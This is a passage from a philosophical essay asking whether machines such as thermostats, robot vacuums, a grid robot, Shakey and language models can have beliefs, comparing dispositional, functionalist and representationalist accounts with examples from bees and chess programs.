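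The story gives good reason to think the broad word would be useful. It gives less reason to think the broad word captures what we already mean, since a broad word can be useful without meaning the same as a narrower one. "Vehicle" is often more useful than "car", but people who talk about cars don't mean vehicles in general. Schwitzgebel's phrase "or should have meant" allows for this by making the conclusion partly a recommendation. He also grants that the ordinary concept of belief has conflicting elements, and that people tend to think of beliefs as things stored inside us.

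His recommendation also avoids defining belief by details of human architecture, which would rule out robots and aliens before we look at what they can do. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel raises a related objection to theories that identify beliefs with inner representations. But the schmelief argument does not cover robots without experiences, even ones that avoid plaid dungarees, because Jordan feels everything that Trina feels.

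### In-between believers and belief*

In Schwitzgebel's terms, such a machine is at best an in-between believer. He illustrates in-between believing with a human example, Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend she sincerely denies it, but she gets suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and in a certain mood she would admit it to her therapist. She is confident in some situations that he doesn't smoke and confident in others that he does, which is different from being unsure, as she might be about a coin toss. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all these dispositions, there is nothing left to find out about what she really believes.

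A robot without experiences would be an in-between case for a different reason. It might have most of the behavioural dispositions and many of the cognitive ones, but none of the phenomenal ones. We could know everything about how it works and still have no yes-or-no answer to whether it believes. Schwitzgebel expects people's intuitions to differ about a being that acts like a believer but feels nothing. He thinks people would more firmly deny that the being believes if it had the wrong experiences, such as secret delight at the dungarees it refused to wear.

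A robot without experiences could be a clear case of belief*, which requires only the right behavioural dispositions and cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behaviour. The schmelief argument applies here too. Trina, Jordan and a well-behaved robot have something in common, which we can call "belief*". If the broader word is always the better one to use, then "belief" ought to mean belief*. Schwitzgebel partly agrees. He expects people to drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, and eventually to regard the new use as literal. But he doesn't think the word means that now, because when we ask what people believe, we also care about what they feel.

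### Conditions for belief* in a machine that acts

Schwitzgebel gives five conditions for saying that a language model believes* something. The conditions concern the text the model produces, but each has a counterpart for an agent that acts. The table uses the proposition that a patient's pills are in the second drawer.

| Condition for a language model | Counterpart for a pill-fetching robot |
|---|---|
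| It consistently outputs the proposition, or something similar, when someone asks directly | It goes to the second drawer whenever someone sends it for the pills |
| It often outputs the proposition when it is relevant to another topic | It takes the pills into account in other jobs, such as by not parking a laundry cart in front of the drawer |
| It rarely denies the proposition or its obvious consequences, or outputs a claim of ignorance | It rarely acts as though the pills were elsewhere, such as by searching a cupboard |
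| It combines the proposition with others it believes* to reach conclusions that matter | If the drawer is locked, it collects the key first |
| These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against the proposition appears | It keeps doing all this, from any starting point, until it finds the drawer empty |

Schwitzgebel considers the vagueness of these conditions a virtue. He recommends attributing belief* whenever the fit is good enough for the purpose at hand. A nurse deciding whether to send the robot or go herself can accept a looser fit than a philosopher would.

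Breadth of dispositions matters more for a silent machine than for one that talks. If a language model outputs "the pills are in the second drawer", the sentence expresses a particular proposition, but a robot's rolling to the second drawer doesn't. The robot might be going there to collect the pills, dust the drawer or recharge at a socket behind it. Its behavior in other conditions narrows this down. If it fetches the key when the drawer is locked, takes out the right number of pills and stops going there once it has used them up, it is hard to explain these actions together without mentioning the pills.

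### What the robot does when someone moves the pills

Suppose the robot left the pills in the second drawer yesterday, and someone moved them to a cupboard while it was away. At pill time the robot rolls to the second drawer. Schwitzgebel adapts this case from the false-belief task, which developmental psychologists use to test whether a child can predict where a person will look for an object moved while that person was away. He thinks it is natural to say that the robot goes to the drawer because it believes the pills are still there.

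The explanation is a good one because the pills' actual position can't explain the robot's route and would lead us to expect it at the cupboard. But the robot might just go to the second drawer every morning at eight. We could test this by letting the robot itself put the pills in the third drawer one evening. If it goes there the next morning, it is not following a fixed routine. Even then, an engineer can say that it drives to whichever drawer's number is in its memory, and so far there is no obvious reason to add that it believes anything.

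The robot's behavior at the empty drawer is more revealing. A very simple robot would close its gripper on nothing, roll to the bedside and offer the patient an empty hand. Schwitzgebel's robot would at least not do this. It might start a search, call for help, or ask whether somebody has moved the pills. If a nurse had asked it earlier, it would have told her they were in the drawer. These responses make sense for an agent that took the pills to be in the drawer and then discovered its mistake. The engineer could describe each response separately, but she would have to add to her description for every new situation. Someone who attributes the belief* can predict responses nobody has yet observed, for example that the robot won't order more pills before opening the drawer.

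Schwitzgebel says a robot like this would meet reasonable behavioural criteria for belief*, provided it is sophisticated enough in other ways, such as its use of language. A robot that can only drive to the drawer where it last left the pills falls well short of those criteria, even though it also goes to the wrong drawer when someone moves them.

### A thermostat and a robot vacuum

Schwitzgebel wants the pattern to hold robustly and across a wide variety of situations. These are separate requirements because a machine can respond reliably in just one kind of situation.

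The thermostat is such a machine. It meets the first condition for believing that the room is too cold, because it calls for heat whenever its sensor registers a low enough temperature. Its responses also never contradict each other, though this is easy for a device with a single switch. It has no other tasks to which the cold could be relevant, and it doesn't combine the information that the room is cold with other information to reach a conclusion. Stability is hard to assess, because the thermostat follows its latest reading. McCarthy's candle under the sensor is enough to change its response, whereas a person in a cold room could notice the candle and keep her coat on. The thermostat has only one of the dispositions that go with this belief in a person, which is to call for heat. A person would also tend to close windows, fetch jumpers, complain and expect others to complain.

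Suppose a robot vacuum stores a map of a flat and has marked a patch of floor by the window as blocked because an armchair stands there. The vacuum steers round the patch when it cleans and when it returns to its charger, and it allows for the detour when it calculates whether its battery will last. If the armchair blocks the only way into an alcove, the vacuum leaves the alcove out of its plan. If someone moves the armchair overnight, the vacuum still steers round the empty patch in the morning until its sensors detect clear floor and it corrects its map.

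This vacuum meets some version of all five conditions, but only for getting around a floor. It is better to say that it believes* the patch is blocked than that it believes* there is an armchair by the window, since it would treat a crate in exactly the same way. Schwitzgebel describes a similar pattern in people, which he calls modularized believing. A driver may know exactly when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but be unable to put this into words. She matches the stereotype for a belief only within a narrow practical domain, so she is an in-between case. The vacuum seems to be an in-between case of belief* for much the same reason.

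Schwitzgebel's blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) allows stereotypes that scientists construct as well as those of everyday psychology, so an engineer could write an easier one for thermostats to match. But if she included only what thermostats do, every working thermostat would match it perfectly, and the match would not be evidence of belief. The standard for belief has to come from somewhere else, such as what people do when they think a room is too cold.

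Language models have almost the opposite problem to the thermostat: they can answer questions on nearly anything, but may not answer consistently. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told him that the element two to the right of manganese in the periodic table was iron, and then in the same reply that it was cobalt. The strongest models of 2026 seem more coherent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of them screening patients for kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision. They inferred a single degree of belief from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent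 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. This is good evidence of coherence, but not of stability under pressure. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested stability in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, using 16 models and five basic facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship and to general doubts about knowledge, but gave no evidence against the facts. All the models eventually endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement, though some newer ones took longer to do so. The test was severe, since one lapse in five runs counted as giving way, and it was not run on humans. Strong models may therefore have beliefs* about many ordinary matters, but less stable ones than Schwitzgebel's fifth condition requires.

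### Do beliefs have stereotypes at all?

A more general objection is that beliefs, unlike personality traits, don't have stereotypes. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, point out that what a person does because of a belief depends on her other mental states. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates thought so and drank it. The belief that it is 6.30 a.m. may lead one person to go back to sleep and another to get up to catch a train. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has little to do with most people's desires, so its stereotype might include little more than a tendency to say so when trying to be informative. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored information, and that dispositions are among their effects. They compare defining a belief by its dispositions to defining the distance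 between two places by how long the journey takes on each form of transport.

The best reply is that the dispositions can mention desires. Schwitzgebel observes that a woman who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off a suitor, and he counts this disposition as part of her belief, not an exception to it. Socrates' drinking the hemlock also fits his belief, given that he was willing to carry out his sentence. Moore and Botterill anticipate this reply and object that the list of dispositions for "it is 6.30 a.m." would be hopelessly long and varied. But Schwitzgebel never claimed that anyone could complete such a list. He thinks people can work out new entries when they need them, even for a belief nobody has considered before, such as that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard. The Napoleon belief also has more dispositions than Moore and Botterill allow. Someone who has it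 would conclude that Napoleon died on an island, and would be surprised to read that he died in Paris.

The drawback of this reply is that if we describe the dispositions in terms of desires, we can't use them to explain belief to someone who doesn't yet understand any mental concepts. Schwitzgebel accepts this for people, because he never meant to reduce talk about the mind to talk about behaviour. It is more awkward for a robot, since we can't assume that it has desires. We have to attribute goals and beliefs* to it together, then check whether the combination fits what it does.

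Moore and Botterill are also right about how people work out the new entries, which the reply leaves unexplained. Presumably people ask what would satisfy the believer's desires if the bowling ball were full of custard. If so, the way the belief combines with different desires holds the pattern together. The thermostat has only one goal, so its state has no other goal to combine with. The pill-fetching robot could have two. If its second goal were to keep a confused patient away from the pills, the same record of where it left them could lead it to guard the second drawer instead of opening it.

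## Belief as a state with a functional role, separate from goals

A robot keeps its information separate from its goals if it can use the same record of where the pills are either to fetch them or to guard them. For functionalists, this separation is part of what makes a state a belief. They hold that a belief is any inner state that typically results from perception and inference and that, together with desires, causes action. It might be a pattern of activity in a brain or a number in a memory cell. Schwitzgebel holds that believing something is having certain dispositions, whereas functionalists of this kind hold that the belief is the state that produces those dispositions.

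### Armstrong's formula and Lewis's definition

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong published an early version of this view in 1968. He defined a mental state as primarily "a state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". This works well for an intention to open a door, which normally leads the person to open it. But Godfrey-Smith (2020) argues in *Materialism, Then and Now* that beliefs have no such typical result. Moore and Botterill raised the same problem for dispositional stereotypes. Someone who believes that Baltimore is in Maryland might give the wrong answer even on a quiz show with a million dollars at stake, because she thinks the money would corrupt her.

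Armstrong tried to address this problem by comparing perception to getting a key. A baby who can see the difference between a green block and a blue one can treat them differently if it wants to, just as someone with a key can open a door if she wants to. Godfrey-Smith objects that this abandons the formula. He is right, since a key does not tend to open doors by itself, but the comparison still describes belief better than the formula does.

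Godfrey-Smith thinks the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already made more progress in 1926. On Ramsey's model, people hold beliefs to different degrees and choose the action with the best expected result. The expected result is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's degree of belief that it will happen. Suppose taking the wrong road would add 1,000 yards to a person's walk. If she is 90 per cent confident that her road is right, it is worth walking up to 100 extra yards to ask someone (0.1 × 1,000). At 88 per cent, it is worth walking up to 120. A small difference in her behaviour can therefore reveal a small difference in her beliefs, but only if we know how much she minds walking.

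We are then explaining belief and desire in terms of each other. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to do this without circularity. He imagined a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they understand the rest of the story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and no other three people did, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

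Lewis proposed to treat everyday psychology as a story of this kind. We collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another, and join them into one long sentence. To allow for a few mistakes, we require only that most of the platitudes be true. A drastically shortened version might have just two mental terms, b for belief and d for desire:

- Light from an object at a place causes a b-state that corresponds to that place.
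- Bodily needs or instructions cause a d-state that corresponds to some outcome.
- A b-state and a d-state together cause movements that would produce the outcome if the object were at that place.

Call this theory T[b, d]. Replacing b and d with variables gives a definition of both at once:

(b, d) = the one pair (x, y) such that T[x, y].

The right-hand side of the definition contains no mental words, so we don't have to understand either belief or desire before the other. We also don't need a separate definition for every belief, because Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates a believer to propositions, much as temperature relates an object to numbers.

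Lewis's method defines mental terms together, so if nothing in a machine comes close to fitting the theory, the machine has none of the states the theory defines. Everyday platitudes about the mind also cover pains and sensations, which Lewis defined by their causal roles too, and a machine without such states might fall too far short of the whole theory to have any beliefs. Anyone who wants to define belief without reference to pains and sensations has to apply the method to a smaller theory about perception, belief, desire and action.

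### Information that can serve different goals

On Stalnaker's definition, believers tend to do what would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. This explicitly separates belief from desire, because it covers a believer's desires "whatever they are". Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, describes this as the forward-looking half of Stalnaker's account. The backward-looking half is that a belief indicates something, p: under optimal conditions, the believer is in that state only if p, and is in it because of p or something that entails p.

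A thermostat easily meets the backward-looking condition, since a working one calls for heat only when, and because, the room is cold. The words "whatever they are" cause the difficulty. If keeping the room at a fixed temperature is the only goal the thermostat could have, we can't vary the goal to see whether the same state leads to different actions. The definition, read literally, might still include the thermostat, because the thermostat acts in a way that would satisfy its one goal. But we couldn't distinguish its taking the room to be cold from its being set to call for heat.

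The philosopher Ruth Millikan described states in which belief and goal are not separate. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. A shopping list is what Millikan calls directive, with the same direction of fit as a desire, while an inventory of what someone has bought is descriptive, with the same direction of fit as a belief. She argues that some representations are both at once, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

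Millikan's simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call describes, because it works properly only if there is food where the hen is, and it also directs, because its function is to bring the chicks there. It presumably moves the chicks directly, without their having to infer that they should go from a belief about the food and a desire to eat. Millikan considers representations that describe and direct at once more primitive than either beliefs or desires. An animal can use a purely descriptive state only by combining it with a goal, and a purely directive state only by combining it with information about how things are. It therefore needs some capacity for practical inference before it can benefit from having the two separately.

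The content McCarthy attributes to the thermostat, "the room is too cold", fits Millikan's account well because the word "too" already includes the goal. The thermostat's state varies with the temperature and turns on the furnace, and manufacturers keep copying the mechanism because it does both. On Millikan's account, it is natural to call this a single state that means both "it is cold" and "heat the room", and that is neither a belief nor a desire.

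This applies best to a thermostat with a fixed setting. A thermostat with a dial has one part that registers the temperature and another that holds the set point. At 18 degrees, it turns on the heat if the dial is set to 20 but not if it is set to 16. The same reading can combine with different settings, which supports McCarthy's alternative map, with one belief about the temperature and another about what it should be. On a functional view, the second is better described as a goal. The dial gives the thermostat the separation that functionalists require, but only to a very small degree, since every setting is the same kind of goal and the thermostat can only turn the heat on or off.

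Humans also have mixed states. Millikan suggests that an intention both directs what a person will do and represents what will happen, so that she can plan around it. Schwitzgebel goes further in a blog post, *desiring valuing and believing good* (2012), where he doubts that there is a sharp line between states that represent and states that motivate. This is a good reason not to require each of a believer's states to be only one or the other. The distinction still matters, because the same belief about where the pills are can serve someone who wants to take them and someone who wants to hide them.

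### A robot with four locations and three goals

An example shows what separating belief from goals adds. A robot moves on a six-by-six grid with its dock at (0, 0), and coordinates give the number of squares east and then north of the dock. A cup can be at (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2) or (4, 4). The robot's goal can be to collect the cup by driving onto the cup's square, to guard it from the next square to the west, or to photograph it from two squares to the south. Each evening the robot sees the cup and receives an instruction, and the next morning it acts in the dark.

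The robot could use a rule controller that stores 12 routes, one for each combination of location and goal. In the evening the controller writes the number of one route into a single memory cell, and in the morning the robot drives that route.

The alternative is a route controller, which stores seven values: the four locations, and a displacement for each of the three goals. The displacement is (0, 0) for collecting, (−1, 0) for guarding and (0, −2) for photographing. It keeps the cup's location L in one cell and the current displacement G in another. In the morning it computes the route from the robot's own position R:

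route = L + G − R.

To guard a cup at (4, 2), starting from the dock, the robot has to travel (4, 2) + (−1, 0) − (0, 0) = (3, 2), or three squares east and two north. The rule controller has the same route in its list, and the two controllers agree in all 12 cases. A single route does not show where the robot takes the cup to be, because the robot drives two squares east and two north both to collect a cup at (2, 2) and to photograph one at (2, 4).

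Suppose someone adds a fourth goal, to light the cup from the square just north of it. A robot with the rule controller can't do this until an engineer writes four more routes, bringing the total to 16. The route controller needs only one more displacement, (0, 1). It can then send the robot four squares east and three north to light a cup at (4, 2), although nobody wrote that route and the robot has never driven it.

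The controllers also differ if the operator changes the goal overnight, when the robot can no longer see the cup. The route controller replaces the displacement and keeps the location. The rule controller stores only a route number, so it needs more rules to determine which number to switch to. With three goals there are 24 possible switches, because each of the 12 routes has two alternatives, and with four goals there are 48. If an engineer writes rules for all of them, the robot will change course as well as it would with the route controller, but the engineer will have to write many more rules for each new goal.

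Lewis's definition, applied to the small theory above, picks out the two cells of the route controller. What the robot sees sets one cell, an instruction sets the other, and together they cause the movement. The rule controller has only one cell, which both indicates where the cup is and directs the robot along a route, so the cell's state is of Millikan's mixed kind. An observer could work out the cup's location from the route number, but the mechanism never uses the location separately from the route.

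Even for the route controller, it is hard to say exactly what the robot believes. On Stalnaker's view, it matters which possibilities a belief distinguishes, but not how the believer stores it. This suits a robot whose location cell just distinguishes four possible positions of a cup. But a necessary truth holds in every possibility, so all necessary truths count as the same proposition. On this view, Stanley infers, there is only one mathematical truth and everybody knows it. The grid robot, if it believed anything, would presumably believe every theorem of arithmetic. A sensible functionalist will attribute to it only beliefs about facts that could have been different, such as the cup being at (4, 2).

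### The case for beliefs in bees and ants

The grid robot is a contrived example, designed in a way that makes the separation between beliefs and goals easy to see. Peter Carruthers argues that bees and ants have evolved a similar separation. In *On Being Simple Minded*, he requires distinct belief states and desire states that interact to choose among possible actions. He does not think it is enough that someone could usefully take the intentional stance towards an insect. The states must also have structure and interact in ways that depend on it.

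Much insect behaviour fails this test. An Australian digger wasp builds a tower over her burrow and then adds a bell-shaped top, which keeps out a smaller parasitic wasp. If someone drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole instead of repairing it. Carruthers explains this as a fixed series of routines, each guided by perception and ended by a simple rule. Choosing between routines is not enough to pass the test either. Some male crickets sing to attract females while others wait silently near a singer, and a silent cricket may start to sing if someone removes the singers. Carruthers accepts that something like a decision takes place in the cricket, but does not think it involves beliefs and desires.

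Navigation gives better evidence. The Tunisian desert ant tracks its position by combining each direction it travels, which it gets from polarised light in the sky, with an estimate of the distance. If an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it is 50 metres from its nest and can head straight back. It has never walked that line before, so habit doesn't explain the return journey.

Bees navigate in this way too, and they also use landmarks and the dances of other bees. A dancing bee moves in a figure of eight. The angle of her run through the middle, measured from the vertical, gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. Carruthers argues that a bee can use the same information for different purposes. For example, a bee with the information that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive flies 200 metres north from the hive when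 she wants nectar, and 200 metres south from the nectar when she wants to return.

Carruthers argues that bees combine information about what the food is and where it is before they act. They ignore dances for even rich food if it is too far away, and are less likely to dance for distant food themselves, which they would not do if the taste of nectar simply triggered a routine for flying wherever the dance indicates. He also considers whether a bee might have separate systems for scouting, returning home, returning to food, dancing and following dances, like Rodney Brooks's robots, which connect inputs to outputs without a central store of beliefs. He calls this wildly implausible because each system would have to repeat the same demanding calculations. This argument is reasonable, though evolution does not always produce efficient designs.

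The evidence that bees have mental maps is weaker. In one experiment from the 1980s, bees released at an unfamiliar place flew directly to food if there was a prominent landmark nearby, but other researchers could not reproduce this. A study from 2000 found that bees which had hardly left the nest could return quickly from distant points. As Carruthers notes, this shows either that they had a map or that they had learned the direction home from particular landmarks. His argument can hold even if bees have no map, provided that they use the same piece of stored information for more than one goal.

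Millikan accepts that a dance may lead a bee to mark the nectar's location on an inner map. But if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, Millikan would treat it as both a description and a command. Whether bees have beliefs therefore depends partly on what else they use the mark for. Carruthers has the stronger case for bee beliefs if the mark also helps a bee find her way home and decide whether to dance.

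Carruthers also considers the philosopher Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, which requires that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. A bee can represent where a possible nest site is relative to the hive, but it probably never represents where one site is relative to another. Carruthers answers that bees have no interest in such relations and may be unable to work them out, but that this does not show that their states lack the parts needed to represent them. There are also many combinations that people never think of, such as that mountains are harder to eat than rocks. The comparison is not quite fair, because a person can think this as soon as someone mentions it, while perhaps no circumstances would lead a bee to compare two nest sites in this way. It is safer to say that a bee's concepts combine within a narrow range.

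To match the bee, an artificial agent would need somewhat more than the route controller has. Its goals would need to change with its condition and circumstances, as a bee's do, whereas an operator chooses the grid robot's goal. The agent would also need to gather information in several ways and store it in a form that all its goals could use. The parts of its records, such as "cup", "dock", a direction and a distance, would need to be able to combine in new ways. All of this seems achievable with ordinary engineering. A robot vacuum that uses one map to clean and to find its charger, and turns back when its battery is low, already has much of what is needed. Carruthers thinks a mind might have only a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief. An engineer can also examine a robot's design, so we need not infer its architecture from its behaviour.

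### Whether these creatures might experience nothing

Carruthers attributes beliefs to bees while denying that they have conscious experiences. Michael Tye, however, connects the two, arguing that sensory states are conscious if they are ready to directly affect beliefs and desires. Since bees learn and pursue goals flexibly, he concludes that they have conscious experiences. If he is right, a machine with the bee's architecture might have them too, and dropping the experiential requirement for belief would make less difference than it seems to.

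Hermanson (2008), in *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, rejects this inference by comparing bees to people with blindsight. These people have damage to the primary visual cortex and insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess, they can locate flashes and identify simple shapes there with surprising accuracy, and they improve with practice. Hermanson argues that if the way bees process information counts as belief, the processing in blindsight may count too, though it involves no visual experience. If neither counts, Tye's theory gives no reason to think bees are conscious. Hermanson suspects that bees are "natural zombies" but stays neutral on whether they have beliefs. He is also more doubtful than Carruthers about bees' inner maps, and thinks that most or all insects may learn only by conditioning.

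Hermanson's best reason for doubting that blindsight involves belief is functional. A thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of her visual field, so she does not use the information to satisfy her desires. The example is awkward, as he acknowledges, because blindsight does not enable people to recognise a glass of water. But this is the right kind of reason for anyone who thinks belief does not require experience, because it depends on the information failing to combine with goals. It would count equally against belief in a robot whose sensor readings did not combine with its goals.

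He also proposed a test adapted from work on monkeys. Researchers would train a bee to land on one coloured pad after a light had appeared and on another when none had. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex can touch the place where a light appeared on their blind side, but then choose the response for "nothing there". A bee that could locate the light but not classify it as present would resemble these monkeys. We might learn something about animals from the test, but it would not work for machines, because an engineer could make the grid robot pass it with a light sensor and two rules, and that would not show that the robot has experiences.

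### Block's objection that the definitions admit too much

Ned Block objected in the 1970s that functional definitions of mental states are too liberal. In his best-known example, the people of China use radios and simple instructions to control an artificial body, each doing the job of one small part of a mind. Together they reproduce the functional organisation of a human being. If functional role is all that matters, the whole system has every mental state that the human being has, which Block found very hard to accept.

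Block's example is most persuasive about experience, and he put most weight on states such as pain. It is hard to believe that a population with radios has experiences as a single system. If belief does not require experience, it is less obvious that the system has no beliefs. Suppose the body looked for its pills where it had left them, asked who had moved them and then tried the cupboard. Someone who still denied that the system believed anything would need a reason other than its lack of feeling.

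Simpler machines are harder cases for these definitions. A drinks machine records how much money a customer has put in and, separately, which drink she has chosen. With the same credit, it dispenses tea or coffee depending on her choice. If belief requires only a state that carries information and combines with a separate goal to cause action, the machine believes that she has paid. A thermostat with a dial also qualifies, because its temperature reading is separate from the temperature set on the dial.

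A functionalist can reply by adding requirements to the role. Beliefs should respond to several kinds of evidence, lead to further beliefs by inference and serve a wide range of goals. These conditions exclude the drinks machine and the thermostat, but they may also exclude the cases that seemed more promising. The grid robot's single record of the cup's location leads to no further beliefs, and Carruthers's bees may be unable to work out how two landmarks are related. If the role includes everything in common-sense psychology, such as pain and the belief that one is in pain, no simple machine will come close to filling it. Block saw this danger and called definitions chauvinistic if they exclude genuine minds for being unlike ours.

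Lewis allows a state to count if it comes near enough to filling the role, but he admits that "near enough" is hard to analyse. A reasonable guide is how many different goals the same information can serve, because the more goals it can serve, the less we can explain the state as a command to do one particular thing. By that measure, the robot vacuum is closer to having beliefs than the drinks machine, which can use its record of the money only to decide whether to sell a drink.

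## Belief as a stored representation

A robot vacuum can use one map both to clean and to find its charger because the map stays in memory, where several parts of the program can read it. Representationalists hold that beliefs are records of this kind. On their view, to believe p is to have an inner representation with the content p, and to store and use it in the way distinctive of belief. A representation's content is what it represents, such as that the pills are in the second drawer.

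The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its best-known form. He held that people think in an inner code, the language of thought, whose representations have parts much as sentences have words. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Against dispositionalism* (2017), the thought that tigers have stripes and the thought that tigers are orange are both about tigers because they share a part that stands for tigers. The parts can also recur in new combinations, so people can think new thoughts.

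Whether a representation is a belief or a desire depends on how the mind uses it. Philosophers often picture a belief box and a desire box, and say that either can hold the same representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike this picture because it suggests that all our beliefs are stored in one place. They think its point is that someone can believe, want or doubt the same thing by using one representation in different ways.

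In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) evaluate artificial systems using Fodor's three-part test for whether a theory posits beliefs and desires. The states must have contents that can match or fail to match the world, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. Nothing in the test refers to experience or sets a minimum number of beliefs. An encyclopedia on a shelf fails because its sentences don't cause any behaviour. A small program that stores a few sentences and acts on them is much more likely to pass.

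### From the camera to the plan

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* describes such a program, which McCarthy first proposed in 1959. It would store sentences in a logical language and decide what to do by inference from them. A television camera would supply three colour intensities for each point on a 512-by-512 grid, or 786,432 numbers. The program would also represent the scene as a list of regions and, at a further level, as a list of physical objects and their parts. Stored sentences would state what these lists represent. The program could add sentences by inference, by computing them from its observations, or by interpreting some of its inputs as messages.

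McCarthy hoped that, by his criteria for attributing beliefs, this program would count as believing the sentences its designer had put into it. He admitted that it would be embarrassing if the criteria produced an entirely different set. We can check a belief attributed to the program against its memory, which we can't do with the thermostat.

In the late 1960s, the Stanford Research Institute built a robot along these lines called Shakey, a wheeled cabinet with a camera that moved between a few rooms and pushed boxes around. Its planning program worked from a database of facts in logical notation. A simplified version of one task shows how a fact obtained through the camera guides the robot's movement.

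1. While Shakey is in room 2, its camera takes a picture, and a vision program works out that there is a box on the floor.
2. The program adds INROOM(BOX1, ROOM2) to the database. Shakey then drives to room 1, and the database records that too.
3. An operator gives Shakey the goal INROOM(BOX1, ROOM1).
4. The planner finds that the goal is not among the stored facts, so it looks for an action that would make it true. Pushing the box through the door would do so, but only if Shakey and the box start in the same room.
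5. According to the database, they are in different rooms. The planner therefore puts another action first, which is to drive through the door to room 2.
6. Shakey carries out the plan. The program deletes INROOM(BOX1, ROOM2) and adds INROOM(BOX1, ROOM1).

The fact in step 2 and the goal in step 3 are formulas in the same language that differ only in the room number. Shakey uses the fact as a description of the world and the goal as something to bring about, as the picture of the two boxes suggests. If someone had carried the box to room 3 before step 6, the stored fact would have been false, and Shakey would have driven to room 2 because of it. If the database had listed the box in room 3 from the start, the same planner would have sent Shakey to room 3.

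Shakey therefore plausibly passes Fodor's test. The formula about the box can be false, it helps cause what Shakey does, and Shakey does what would achieve its goal if the formula were true. Shakey does less well on Schwitzgebel's account, because it has very few of the dispositions that go with believing that a box is in the next room. It can't mention the box to anyone or worry about tripping over it. Under representationalism, then, a machine that can do very little can be a better candidate for belief than one that does far more without storing any facts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favour representations with a language-like structure but say that representationalists need not insist on it, so a robot vacuum's map could qualify too.

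### The program that brought its queen out early

Dennett used a remark about a chess program to argue that a believer need not store what it believes. A chess programmer had said that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, since an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing its queen. Yet nothing in the program's memory meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

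Suppose a chess program scores positions partly by counting the squares its pieces can reach. At the start of a game the queen can't move at all, but from the middle of an empty board it can reach 27 squares. If the program looks only a couple of moves ahead, it will tend to bring the queen out at once, because its search stops before the queen gets into trouble. The tendency comes from the scoring rule and the short search together, and neither includes an instruction to bring the queen out early.

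In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) recalls a talk at which the roboticist Maja Mataric showed a video of her robots moving through the laboratory as a group. She said that they were flocking, but that this was not what they thought they were doing. Dennett took this as an example of systems behaving surprisingly successfully without needing to represent explicitly what they were doing.

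A representationalist can answer that the chess program has a habit of bringing its queen out early but no belief that it should. The program stores where the pieces are and uses that information to compare moves, so it might believe that its queen is under attack. But it stores no principle about early queens that it could revise or combine with new information, such as the fact that today's opponent punishes early queens. McCarthy drew a similar distinction between using a law of logic and believing it.

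This answer seems right about the program, but it also implies that a person who plays chess the same way, and has never put the principle into words, does not believe it either. Yet the programmer's remark predicted the rival's play as well as many ordinary attributions of belief predict what people do. Representationalists have to say that we speak loosely when we attribute beliefs in such cases, and that we probably do so quite often.

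### Eight planets, and fewer than 127

If Joe knows that there is beer in his fridge, we would say he also believes that there is beer in his kitchen, that his fridge isn't empty, and that he needn't leave the house to find a beer. He probably hasn't stored each of these beliefs separately. Schwitzgebel, in a passage that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote, gives the example of someone who believes that there are eight planets. She also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine. But does she believe that there are fewer than ten, or fewer than 127, or that Shakespeare probably had too low an estimate of their number? The list is endless, so nobody could store every item on it. On a dispositional account, she can match the stereotype for some of these beliefs better than for others. A representationalist seems to need a yes-or-no answer for each one.

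Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a person literally believes what she has stored and can infer the rest when she needs it. Since inference takes time, they predict that someone who has stored only that there are eight planets will judge "there are eight planets" faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". If she lacks one of the concepts in a sentence, she can't judge it until she acquires that concept. They admit that speed alone can't show whether a belief was stored or inferred, because remembering an old password may take longer than working out for the first time that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush.

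An engineer can see, without timing anything, that Shakey has stored INROOM(BOX1, ROOM2) and would have to infer that the box is not in room 1. It is still odd to say that Shakey doesn't believe the second fact until it draws the inference. The same view implies that most people didn't believe that wild zebras go without overcoats until Dennett brought it up. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that a serious representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription", but they would rather give up the intuitions than the theory. A milder position would count a system as believing whatever it can readily infer from what it has stored. This is closer to ordinary usage, but it brings back Schwitzgebel's question of where to stop.

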